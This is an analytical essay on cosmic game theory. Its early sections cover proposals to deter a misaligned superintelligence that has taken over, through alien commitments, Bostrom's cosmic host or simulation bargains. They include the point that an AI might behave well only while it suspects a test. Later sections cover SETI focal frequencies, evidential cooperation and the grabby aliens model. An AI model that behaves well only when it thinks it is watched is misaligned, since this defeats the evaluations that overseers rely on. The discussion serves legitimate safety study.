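*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humans try to create the missing punishers by sending a message into space. The message would contain what we know about alignment, the problem of making an AI share its makers' values, and a commitment about how any aligned AI we build will treat the AIs it meets as it expands. Our AI will share the universe only with AIs that are aligned with their makers and whose makers have made the same commitment. It will turn against unaligned AIs, and against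 aligned ones whose makers knew of the commitment and didn't join.

If enough civilisations joined, a misaligned AI from Earth would expect to run into enemies. It might then adopt some of our values to avoid a war. The post estimates how much it would give up. If AIs expand in all directions at the same constant speed, the volume each controls is proportional to the cube of its age. If the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources, an AI of age t that meets one of age u loses with probability

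u³ / (t³ + u³)

An AI twice as old as its opponent has a one in nine chance of losing, so it would give up as much as 11% of its resources to avoid an otherwise certain war. An AI three times as old would give up at most about 3.6%.

The post concedes that nobody knows how to send the message. With current technology, radio signals from Earth stay legible for a few hundred light years at most, while the civilisations concerned may be millions or billions of light years away. The suggested alternatives include a giant mirror that makes the Sun seem to blink, and hardy bacteria with the message written in their DNA. The post admits that the plan may require an aligned AI in the first place. (Its fallback is that making the commitment is evidence that others will make it too, which relies on correlated choices instead of a message.)

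Even a message that arrived might not help. Misaligned AIs could make the opposite promise, to attack aligned ones, which would raise r along with s. Either side would also have a reason to break its promise when the time came, because a war would destroy resources that both wanted.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) gives a broader argument, in which fear of punishment is only one reason for restraint. The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, including any other universes. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because we may be simulated and because the universe may be infinite or one of many. He considers it far from certain that the observable universe contains another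 civilisation.

Members of the host might come to share norms in several ways. Advanced societies might develop similar values as they acquired similar technology. Those in contact could work out rules, as countries do, while those out of contact might predict each other's choices and adjust their own. Even enemies might favour the same rule, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

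The host could influence people it can't reach if they care about what happens in places it controls, because it could act differently there depending on how it predicts they will behave. We would therefore have a selfish reason to follow its norms. Bostrom thinks we could also have moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger, even one strong enough to insist on closing it, may have a moral reason to leave it open. The host might also know more than we do about right and wrong.

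Bostrom infers that we should build a superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", one that is cooperative and modest and does not insist on whatever share of influence seemed fair to its makers. He thinks the host may want us to build one, since a superintelligence could discover the norms and act on them far better than we can. If so, the host would dislike delays that made us more likely never to build it. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer stops voluntarily to check its safety measures while competitors catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global ban. The host would probably mind the ban more, because the pressures behind it could grow and make it permanent.

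The host might also want us to solve alignment. Human values seem fairly easy to satisfy, since most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend to have greedier, conflicting goals, the host might prefer an aligned AI. But Bostrom notes that if alignment failures generally produce the same goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs with that goal, it might prefer us to fail.

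That possibility shows how little we learn about the host's wishes from the claim that it exists. A large enough universe makes it nearly certain that powerful agents exist somewhere but doesn't make p large, because most of them are too far away to reach us. Those distant agents could deter only an AI that cared about distant places and took their predicted reactions into account. Bostrom also doesn't say that cosmic norms would protect humans. He warns that caring only about our own species may be objectionable, so a good cosmic citizen might follow every norm and still not keep us alive. A modest, cooperative AI would be good to build even if there were no host. The advice about timing is harder to defend because it depends on what the host wants, and Bostrom finds it unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would make its character more or less agreeable to the host.

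### If the AI might be in a simulation

Matolcsi's version of the argument has an advantage over the others because its unseen power has a reason to care about humans in particular. The idea goes back at least to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. In Matolcsi's proposal, a human civilisation that has built an aligned superintelligence later runs many realistic simulations of societies about to build AI. In some of them, a misaligned AI takes over. The simulators give that AI ten real planets if it leaves the humans alone and alters itself so that it will never harm them, and at most a server to run on if it doesn't.

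An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it values every planet equally and thinks the probability that it is simulated is q. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it is not, so it should spare the Earth when 10q > 1 − q, or when q is above one in eleven. If delay would lose it far more than one planet, Matolcsi would raise the reward to match.

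The AI has to commit to restraint before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Ordinary deterrence involves no such early commitment, so an AI that explored its surroundings and found nobody to fear might lose its reason for restraint.

One commenter pointed out that an AI that had wiped out humanity could also run simulations, to reassure younger AIs that wiping out humanity is safe. Matolcsi replied that what each side offers matters more than the number of simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that valued all planets equally wouldn't, so the humans should be able to offer more. This is the best reason anyone in this debate has given for thinking that s exceeds r. It still requires the survivors to hand over the planets once they are safe, and another commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child ordering their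 adult self to spend everything on comic books.

Matolcsi was answering the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argued that people who expect an AI to leave us a few stars on game-theoretic grounds are confused. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that the simulations added nothing. An AI that cares about the world outside would consider only how much the survivors will offer in total, and one that cares about the experiences of its copies would regard the plan as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi largely accepted this for ideal reasoners, but doubted that the first AI to take over would be one.

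Soares also doubted that the survivors would have enough to trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, some with more weight than others. Giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean believing that it survives in 20% of the branches, because the outcome may already be almost settled without our knowing which way. If 75 even-odds quantum events would have to go differently for us to survive, the surviving branches have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight. Even if the survivors offered everything they had, they would struggle to buy one star for the rest.

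Matolcsi replied that the survivors could come from branches that split off much earlier. He added that if the outcome were that settled, Soares's own safety work could hardly affect it. Soares answered that it can make sense to work towards an outcome that is already determined if you don't know what it is. He agreed that, starting from 50 years ago, 75 such events would very likely be enough to save us.

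Matolcsi then offered a bet, and while they worked out the terms, Soares changed his mind on two points. He accepted that survivors could identify the right AIs to reward, and that the share of aliens who would honour such a bargain is not vanishingly small. But he still thought the plan amounted to selling us to aliens, and that what happened to us afterwards might depend on their whims.

### What an actual AI would have to believe

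These arguments apply even if no older AIs or simulators exist, as long as the new AI thinks they might and acts on that belief. This makes the arguments easier to test than most claims about unobserved agents, because researchers can experiment on AI systems.

Whether fear of unseen AIs would restrain an AI depends on what probability it gives to unseen punishers, whether it expects more of them to object to killing than to mercy, and how it handles tiny probabilities. Matolcsi worries that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of hypothetical simulators, and many people would refuse too. The AI's goals also matter, because one that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task would gain almost nothing from one more planet and should be easier to deter than one that always wanted more.

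*The Simulation Gambit* predicts that the first human-level AI will mention simulation uncertainty in its private reasoning without prompting, and that more capable AIs will betray each other less in experiments. It says that growing deception without growing openness would refute its theory. But an AI might mention simulations because it has read about them, or cooperate because its developers trained it to.

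A more direct test would give an AI something to gain by harming others and vary only its evidence about unseen observers. The evidence would suggest observers who punish harm in some trials, observers who punish restraint in others, and no observers in the rest. If fear of observers restrains the AI, its behaviour should change between these conditions, and it should do more harm when it expects restraint to be punished. An AI that behaved well in every condition would be reassuring, but something other than fear of unseen observers would be restraining it. The hardest explanation to rule out is that the AI suspects a test and fears the researchers, and that fear would disappear once it had taken over.

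## Treating one's own reasoning as evidence of how others reason

A civilisation that has never met another still knows how its own members reason. If others reason the same way, it can use its own conclusions as evidence of theirs. Radio astronomers do this when they search the frequency they think a sender would expect them to choose. A few decision theorists go further and argue that we should help agents we can never contact, because our helping is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will help us.

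### Meeting without a plan

Schelling asked how people could find each other in New York if they had agreed on no place or time and couldn't communicate. Searching at random would be almost hopeless, but each person can think of the famous landmarks and of noon, and can expect the others to think of them too. These are focal points, choices that people who can't communicate make because each expects the others to find them obvious. When an American television programme tried this in 2006, the players found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

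According to *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (Wright, 2020), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), Schelling also had an interstellar example. In 1959, the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had proposed listening at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, where hydrogen naturally emits radio waves. Hydrogen is the most common element, so radio astronomers anywhere should know this wavelength and might expect others to be listening at it.

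Wright adds some candidate frequencies from physics. Max Planck built a set of units from the constants of gravity, light and quantum theory, and thought they would mean the same to "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". The frequency that corresponds to Planck's unit of energy is far too high to use, since space is opaque to such radiation. Wright therefore multiplies it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Thirteen multiplications give orange light, 15 give a radio frequency of 26.158 gigahertz, and 16 give one of 190.89 megahertz.

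Wright acknowledges that many human habits went into this choice of frequency. Physicists use two versions of Planck's constant, which differ by a factor of 2π and give different frequencies. One could also start from the charge of a quark instead of an electron, or from the mass of the electron, or multiply by some other number. An astronomer might find natural spectral lines more obvious than any frequency built from constants. The sender's and receiver's motions also shift the frequency, so both sides have to correct to the same frame of reference, and there are several plausible ones. The players in New York shared a culture, but Wright points out that there is very little we can be sure we share with aliens.

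Modern receivers have made it less important to guess the right frequency. Breakthrough Listen can search billions of frequencies at once, but to limit false alarms it typically ignores signals weaker than 25 times the noise. An astronomer who checks only two or three frequencies can consider much weaker signals, which Wright says makes the search several times more sensitive.

Astronomers also have to choose where to point their telescopes. Kerins (2020), in *Mutual detectability*, suggests searching around stars in the Earth Transit Zone, the band of sky from which the Earth appears to cross the face of the Sun. A civilisation there could discover the Earth from the dip in sunlight. If its own planet crosses its star as seen from here, we could discover that planet in the same way, and each side could work out what the other can see.

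Kerins then proposes a rule for who should transmit: whichever side has the better evidence about the other. The measure is the amount of starlight a planet blocks over a year, leaving out distance and the quality of anyone's telescopes. For planets at a habitable temperature, the other side has the better evidence roughly when

planet's radius < (star's luminosity)^(−1/7)

with the radius in Earth radii and the luminosity in Suns. Around a red dwarf with 8% of the Sun's luminosity, this covers planets up to about 1.5 times the Earth's radius. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so Kerins concludes that the duty to transmit falls mostly on others and that we can mostly listen.

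When Kerins wrote, K2-155 d was the only potentially habitable transiting planet known in the zone. Its transit signal is 3.3 times as strong as the Earth's, so under Kerins's rule we should be transmitting to it. If the FAST detection from the direction of K2-155 were a real signal, it would have come from a civilisation that should be listening under that rule. Kerins allows that others may measure evidence differently, for instance by the chemistry of a planet's atmosphere, in which case both sides might transmit, or neither.

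### If everyone listens

A focal frequency is useful only if someone transmits on it. Zaitsev's *The SETI Paradox* (2006) calls searching "meaningless if no one feels the need to transmit", and estimates that humanity puts less than 1% as much effort into sending messages as into searching. *Rationale for METI* (2011), which argues for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, says that humanity has spent hundreds of times longer searching than transmitting. If other civilisations behave as we do, they are all listening and there is almost nothing to hear.

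*Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) replies that searches can succeed without messages because, as Smith also argued, civilisations can be visible even when they keep quiet. This is a good defence of searching in general, but it doesn't help the case for focal frequencies, because a civilisation that isn't trying to be found has no reason to use one.

In *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, de Vladar (2012) gave each civilisation a choice between only listening and also broadcasting, to find out when silence is rational. The table shows our payoffs, where c is what we lose by broadcasting and ρ is the value of a two-way exchange.

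| | They only listen | They also broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| We only listen | 0 | 1 + c |
| We also broadcast | −c | ρ |

If an exchange is worth no more than hearing a signal, ρ is 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. We do better by listening, whatever the other civilisation does. It faces the same choice, so both sides listen and get 0, although each would get 1 if both broadcast.

If an exchange is worth much more, mutual broadcasting becomes an equilibrium as well. De Vladar says that this requires ρ to be above 1. With these payoffs it must in fact be at least 1 + c, or a broadcaster would gain by falling silent. Broadcasting is then the better choice if the chance that the other side broadcasts is above

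c / (ρ − 1)

In one of de Vladar's examples, c is 1 and ρ is 200, so a chance of just over 0.5% is enough. But some listeners may be hostile, and may exploit a civilisation that doesn't hear them. If being exploited would lose us 1,000 and one civilisation in ten is hostile, the required chance rises to about 34%. A small share of dangerous listeners can therefore keep civilisations silent even when those civilisations would all like to talk, much as a few nervous civilisations can start a war in the game of suspicion.

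De Vladar nevertheless recommends some broadcasting. The paper assumes that every proportion of hostile civilisations and of broadcasters is equally likely, and derives a formula for how often to send. If exploitation would cost us ten trillion euros, de Vladar recommends messaging between 10 and 100 of every million stars we survey. Oddly, the recommended rate falls as the value of contact, ρ, rises, and it reaches zero once ρ exceeds a sixth of the loss from exploitation.

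The formula gives the frequency at which we would do equally well whether or not conditions favour broadcasting, which isn't the frequency with the highest expected payoff. On the same assumptions, the expected payoff is highest if we never broadcast when ρ is below 1 + 2c + e/2, where e is the loss from exploitation, and always broadcast when ρ is above it. With the example's figures this threshold is 503, so when ρ is 200 we should keep quiet. The model is therefore a fair account of why everyone might be silent, but a poor argument for sending a few messages.

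Kerins thinks unequal evidence breaks the deadlock in which both sides listen and neither sends, because the side that knows more has more to gain from making contact. Unequal evidence changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, since both sides do better by listening however much either knows. A rule that the side that knows more sends first could help if a civilisation would rather send first and wait for a reply than have nobody send. K2-155 d is about 200 light years away, so the wait would be at least 400 years.

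### What a failed search tests

Astronomers have acted on many of these suggestions. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2023), a history of the subject, lists searches at wavelengths of 18 centimetres as well as 21, including one that covered ten nearby stars. *The First High Frequency Technosignature Search Survey with the Sardinia Radio Telescope* (2024) cites a search of Sun-like stars at a 203-gigahertz line of positronium, a short-lived pairing of an electron with its antiparticle. Paul Horowitz and Carl Sagan checked three possible frames of reference in a search published in 1993, and Breakthrough Listen has surveyed stars in the Earth Transit Zone. None of these searches has produced a confirmed signal.

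Suppose a search would certainly have detected a signal sent to us on the chosen frequency, but it found nothing. Then either no civilisation exists around the target stars, or one exists but isn't sending to us, or it is sending on a different frequency, and the result doesn't show which.

How far the failure should lower our estimate that a civilisation exists depends on how much we trusted the other two assumptions. Suppose the prior probability that it exists is 20%. Someone who was 90% sure that it would send, and 90% sure that a sender would use the hydrogen line, should now lower that probability to about 4.5%. Someone who gave sending a 30% chance and the hydrogen line 10% should lower it only to 19.5%. The first person can also avoid most of the reduction by deciding afterwards that hydrogen was never such an obvious choice.

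A receiver that covers a wide band removes the need to guess the exact frequency, so a failed test counts more heavily against the other two assumptions. If the same star were found transmitting at both 26.158 gigahertz and 190.89 megahertz, that would leave little doubt that someone there had reasoned as Planck and Wright did.

### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

A sender and a listener who settle on the same frequency both gain, so neither has a reason to switch. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that similar reasoning can produce cooperation even there. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts his example. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter. Anyone who answers C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, and anyone who answers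 D adds $5 to their own. The letter says that the organiser chose them because they reason alike about such problems.

A player gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But if everyone answers D they get $5 each, and if everyone answers C they get $38 each. Hofstadter thought that players who reason alike will reach the same answer, as schoolchildren do when they divide 507 by 13, so they are really choosing between $38 and $5. He called this superrationality. The players don't have to reason exactly alike. Suppose that when one player answers C, the probability that each of the 19 others does the same is higher by d. Answering C then brings an expected gain of 19 × $2 × d, which is more than the $5 lost by not answering D if d is above about 13 percentage points.

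The argument depends on having little other evidence about what the others will do. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells you that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. You can then learn almost nothing more about their answers from your own, and the reason to cooperate mostly disappears. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few uses on Earth, partly because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. By contrast, any further fact about the others would have helped the players in New York.

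We lack that kind of evidence about agents elsewhere in a very large universe. Oesterheld argues that some of them must reason much as we do, and that many will have different values and will care, as some humans do, about what happens in places they can't reach. If we further their values here whenever we can do so with little sacrifice, that is evidence that they are furthering ours there, even though we can never contact them. Later writers call this evidential cooperation. It doesn't depend on a powerful agent, unlike the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host.

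### How much correlation is enough

Suppose two civilisations will never interact. One cares only about reducing suffering and has almost abolished it at home. The other cares only about art and already has plenty. Each cares about what happens in both places. With some spare resources, each can achieve either 1 unit of what it values itself or, in Oesterheld's illustration, 100 units of what the other values. Each therefore gets 100 units if both help each other, but only 1 if both pursue their own values.

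Let p be the probability that they help if we help, and q the probability that they help if we don't. Helping gives us an expected 100p, and not helping gives us 1 + 100q. Helping is better when

p − q > 1/100

So our choice has to shift the probability by more than one percentage point. If we think they are 52% likely to help when we do and 49% likely when we don't, the shift is three points. Helping is then worth 52 and refusing is worth 50.

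In general, the shift must exceed what we give up divided by what their help is worth to us. If each could achieve only 2 units for the other, we would need a shift of more than 50 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from strangers. Small correlations are therefore enough only where the gains from compromise are very large.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, extends this to many agents who are unsure of one another's values. One example has two kinds of agent and diminishing returns, so that four times the resources achieve twice as much. If each kind thinks that half of the other agents hold the other values, each should devote half its resources to those values, and both expect to achieve 41% more than they would alone. If each thinks the share is a quarter, then under the best compromise each devotes 10% of its resources to the other values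 and expects to gain 5.4%. If the share is a tenth, each devotes about 1.2% and expects to gain 0.6%. The gain falls so quickly because each side gives less and also expects fewer agents to be giving. Treutlein finds that the gain shrinks more slowly when returns diminish faster.

Ordinary equilibria can't represent this kind of cooperation because they treat the players' choices as independent. Treutlein instead uses Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about what everyone will do in which each player's action has the highest expected payoff, given what that action implies about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma qualifies, as does any arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than the ordinary equilibrium. Treutlein proves that if the choices are independent, only the ordinary equilibria remain. These results describe what would follow if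 choices were correlated, but they aren't evidence of correlation.

Since so many arrangements qualify, evidential cooperation also needs a focal point to help the agents settle on one. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets a payoff of 10 and Bob about 3.2. By spending partly on each other's aims, they could reach payoffs of 10 and 4.5, 12.5 and 3.2, or anything along a curve between. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the point that maximises the product of the two players' gains, here about 11.3 and 3.8. Treutlein suggests that distant agents might choose this rule because it follows from a few plausible axioms.

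That is quite a serious difficulty. Oesterheld proposes a different rule, which rescales everyone's values and maximises their sum. Treutlein objects that rescaling can leave some cooperators worse off than if they had never joined. These two humans work on the same problem and accept the same basic argument, yet they find different compromises natural. Aliens would have to settle on the same compromise without communicating.

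### Whether to accept the step

Many philosophers would see no reason to do these calculations. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it would cause, so events in places we can't affect are irrelevant to the choice. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever is in it, yet people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes and 20% only the closed one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

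In his main reply, Oesterheld supposes that the other players are exact copies of you in identical circumstances. They will answer whatever you answer, so D gets you $5 and C gets you $38, and it is hard to see what is rational about D. A causal decision theorist who knew about the copying beforehand would even commit to answering C, since that would cause the copies to have the same commitment. But nobody made the distant civilisations by copying us, so this causal reason to commit doesn't apply to them.

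Critics also say that reasoning from correlation leads to superstition. Suppose a study finds that gum-chewers die of throat abscesses more often than other people, because a gene causes both a taste for gum and a tendency to fatal abscesses. Gum itself protects against the abscesses, so it would be silly to give it up because of the study. Oesterheld answers that the correlation there comes from a gene and not from similar reasoning. Also, someone who decides by thinking about the study has a motive that the people in it lacked, so the decision is poor evidence about whether they have the gene.

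This deals with the gum case, but it also leaves fewer possible partners. As Oesterheld says, if we help others because of an argument about superrationality, our doing so is no evidence of how agents who reject the argument will act. Partners must have thought of the argument, accept it, and care about what happens in distant places.

Few agents may reason as we do, and their decisions may correlate only weakly with ours. Oesterheld replies that a large universe makes up for both. Even if 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us, a billion might remain who do. If our helping makes each of them one percentage point more likely to help, we can expect 10 million more to do so, and their help would easily outweigh the single unit we give up.

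The trouble is that agents who share our values also correlate with us, probably more strongly, and when we compromise so do they. Let f be the fraction of agents who share our values, s the amount by which our helping raises the chance that each of them helps, and d the corresponding amount for each of the rest. With the payoffs from the example and a large number of agents, helping pays when

d/s > f / (100(1 − f))

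The result depends on how our correlation with agents who have other values compares with our correlation with agents who share ours, and on the relative sizes of the two groups. The total number of agents and the absolute strength of the correlations don't matter. If the groups are equally large, the first correlation need only be 1% as strong as the second, but if 99% of agents share our values, it has to be 99% as strong. Treutlein makes the general point that a sceptic who thinks mainly agents with our own values reason like us has a good objection, however big the universe is.

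No one knows how to measure s or d. Treutlein explains that we and a distant agent are in the same position: each side is trying to work out what the other's choice implies about its own, so neither can settle the probabilities before choosing. Max Daniel, who read an early draft, gave this as one of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

Treutlein also mentions that cooperating may be worthwhile even if one gives evidential decision theory only a small chance of being right, because the stakes are much higher on that theory. But if large stakes could always outweigh a small credence, one would always have to act on the theory with the highest stakes, however unlikely it was to be right.

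Oesterheld thinks that biological and cultural evolution give us at least weak evidence about what other civilisations want. If our partners have only a 10% chance of guessing our values correctly, and a wrong guess does us no good, their help is worth 10 units on average instead of 100, and the required correlation in the two-civilisation example rises from one percentage point to ten. If a wrong guess did harm, the required correlation would be higher still. Oesterheld's practical advice is therefore cautious, and most of it would be sensible even if no other civilisations existed: encouraging cooperation and moral reflection on Earth, supporting a plurality of values, and making sure that our descendants, including AI systems, reason well enough about decisions to work out what else to do.

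### One premise, two kinds of evidence

Searches can at least provide evidence about whether others find the hydrogen line obvious. Enough failed searches across enough frequencies would count against anyone being there and transmitting, while a detection would show which frequency the sender found obvious. An astronomer who guesses wrong loses some telescope time.

Evidential cooperation has no such test. Its partners are assumed to be out of reach, so we would observe the same sky whether they are helping us or have never existed, and our observations have a likelihood ratio of 1 between those hypotheses. Experiments on people or AI systems could show whether those who reason alike also choose alike, but they couldn't show that anyone beyond our reach reasons as we do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists later work up to 2025 in its *Overview*, but says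 the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

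## Predictions from expansion and from the date of our appearance

To predict what one civilisation would do, we would need to know something about what it wants, but a prediction about a whole population can require less knowledge. Suppose the Galaxy has produced 10,000 civilisations, and all but one stay in their home systems. If the exception settles a million systems, it holds about 99% of the inhabited systems. The prediction that expanders hold most of the inhabited Galaxy would then be right, even though only one civilisation expanded.

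A civilisation that expands is the one that others are most likely to see or meet. So whatever civilisations are usually like, the argument from expansion requires only that one of them starts to spread and that nothing stops it.

### Time enough for one expander

This is why Hart rejected any explanation of our solitude that didn't cover every civilisation at every time. His estimates for crossing the Galaxy allowed for short stops at most, while Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024) allow for long ones in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*. Their ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light between planets four light years apart, and each new colony takes 1,000 years to establish before it sends out its own ships. A line across the Galaxy has 25,000 such stops, so the crossing takes about 26 million years, nearly all of it spent settling. If the earliest civilisations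 appeared 5 billion years ago, there has been time for 192 successive crossings. Each stop would have to last about 200,000 years for a single crossing to take the full 5 billion years.

A civilisation could cross the Galaxy without filling it. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer also simulate 200 planets scattered over a disc. Each settled planet has a population, an environment and a level of technology that affect one another, and it sends colonists to its nearest neighbour once its population and technology are high enough. Even the largest civilisations eventually stopped spreading, because some of their planets had no neighbours close enough and others had neighbours where every colony died out. This left wide gaps, in which small civilisations survived. The Earth might be in such a gap. But these gaps exist because the settlers need habitable planets nearby. The self-replicating machines in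 Tipler's version of the argument could presumably use any system with raw materials, so they would leave fewer gaps.

Hart's rule also applies within a civilisation. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, points out that a civilisation stays at home only if everyone in it agrees to, because a single decision to launch one self-replicating spacecraft is enough to start expansion. Suppose a civilisation contains 1,000 groups that could launch one, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any million years. The chance that nobody launches is about 37% over the first million years and about 1 in 22,000 over ten million.

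That calculation assumes that the groups are independent and that no one polices them. If old civilisations have lasted because they learned to control their members, as Sandberg and colleagues suggested, they could use the same controls to prevent launches. So anyone who assumes that old civilisations act as single agents can't also rely on a faction breaking away.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) add an argument from selection. On Earth, species, cultures and organisations have tended to move into empty territory when they could, and those that did so often left more descendants. Once a civilisation begins to spread, the colonies at its frontier descend from those that moved on soonest, so eager settlers come to dominate the frontier whatever their motives. This is a good reason to expect an expansion to continue,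 provided that colonies differ and pass their differences on, but a weaker reason to expect one to begin, because this selection can't start until some groups have left home.

### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues use these ideas to build a quantitative model. They divide aliens into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, and quiet ones, which fail to do at least one of these things. The loud civilisations in the model, called "grabby", all expand at the same speed, make their territory look clearly different, and die out only if another grabby civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can begin inside their territory.

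The model has three parameters: a power n, a timescale k and a speed s. The chance that a grabby civilisation has begun in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, as long as no other has taken the region first.

The power comes from the theory of hard steps, which are unlikely evolutionary transitions that must occur before a technological species can appear. Each would take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. If the average wait for a step is a, and the planet is habitable for a much shorter time T, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/a. The chance that two steps, with average waits a and b, both happen in time and in the right order is about T²/(2ab). With n steps the chance is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64.

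On the few planets where all n steps happen within the available time T, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, however hard it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average. Even a step expected to take a trillion years must happen within a few billion for observers to appear.

Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. They assume that the Earth will have been habitable for complex life, or for what led to it, for about 5.4 billion years in total. About 1.1 billion years remain, which implies 3.9 hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5. They use a power of 6 in the model and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible, a wide range that reflects the difference between the two estimates.

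They estimate the timescale from the date at which we appeared. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of those at which grabby civilisations begin. They can then treat today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as one random draw from all the starting dates, which fixes the timescale to within roughly a factor of two. The estimate doesn't require our descendants to become grabby, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they feel they could jump, without jumping.

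The speed estimate is based on astronomers seeing no grabby civilisations. Ignoring the expansion of space, we could see any that began a billion years ago within a billion light years of us. If they spread at 90% of the speed of light, those that began within 900 million light years would already be here, and we would never have evolved. We could see only those that began in the outer shell, which is 27% of the volume. At half the speed of light, the shell is 87.5% of the volume. Seeing none is therefore much less surprising if they spread fast. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, spread at more than half the speed of light.

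With these inputs, simulations give the following picture:

- Grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume.
- Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies that the paper uses, this puts their starting points very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart.
- Our descendants, if they expand, will meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

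The model can also be applied to quiet civilisations, if we assume that grabby ones grow out of them and that they last a million years on average. At a power of 6, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our Galaxy. For one to be active in the Galaxy now, the ratio must be above 10 million. Radio searches of the Galaxy are therefore likely to succeed only if civilisations like ours almost never spread through the universe, so someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of doing so should expect the searches to fail.

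### What the model assumes

The simulations assume that grabby civilisations exist, expand at the same speed without ever stopping, visibly change whole galaxies and prevent new civilisations from arising in their territory. From these assumptions, they calculate the distance between such civilisations, the share of the universe already occupied and the time until contact. Because the simulations assume that grabby civilisations exist, their results aren't evidence that our universe contains any.

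The empty sky can't supply that evidence, because we would be certain to see no grabby civilisations if none existed, but might see some if they did. In one scenario the paper details, with a power of 6 and an expansion speed of half the speed of light, at least three quarters of grabby civilisations can already see another when they begin. Our chance of seeing none would then be at most one in four. A higher speed makes an empty sky more likely, but never as likely as it would be if there were no grabby civilisations.

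The speed estimate also fails if grabby territory looks much like the rest of the sky. Ivliev, who expects machines to expand quietly, argues that the lack of a visible frontier is then much weaker evidence that no one is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that observations of the sky would no longer constrain the speed estimate in that case.

The power law is also an approximation. In the paper's comparison with a more detailed model of star formation and planet lifetimes, it is usually accurate to within a factor of two if we are somewhere in the middle of the sequence of grabby civilisations, but less accurate if we are among the first.

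The remaining evidence is the date of our appearance. About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that is habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce one as a planet that is habitable for 5 billion. So if planets around small, dim, long-lived stars stay habitable, most civilisations should appear there, in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with six hard steps, fewer than 1% of civilisations would have appeared by now if some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, and fewer than 11% even if none stays habitable for more than 10 billion.

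Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early. If they are going to fill the universe within a few billion years, they will prevent later civilisations from arising around dim, long-lived stars. Our date of appearance would then not be unusual among the civilisations that do arise.

### Were there hard steps?

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced hard steps in 1983 to explain a coincidence. Intelligent life took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. These periods differ by only a factor of two, though nothing obvious connects them. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared on a younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as a star like the Sun lasts, that would be a fluke. But if it typically takes far longer, the few planets that produce it will tend to do so late, as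 Earth did. Carter concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

Carter first suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut the estimate of the Earth's remaining habitable time from 5 billion years to between 1 and 2 billion. On that estimate, we appeared later in the habitable period, which allows for more steps. Carter raised the number accordingly in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

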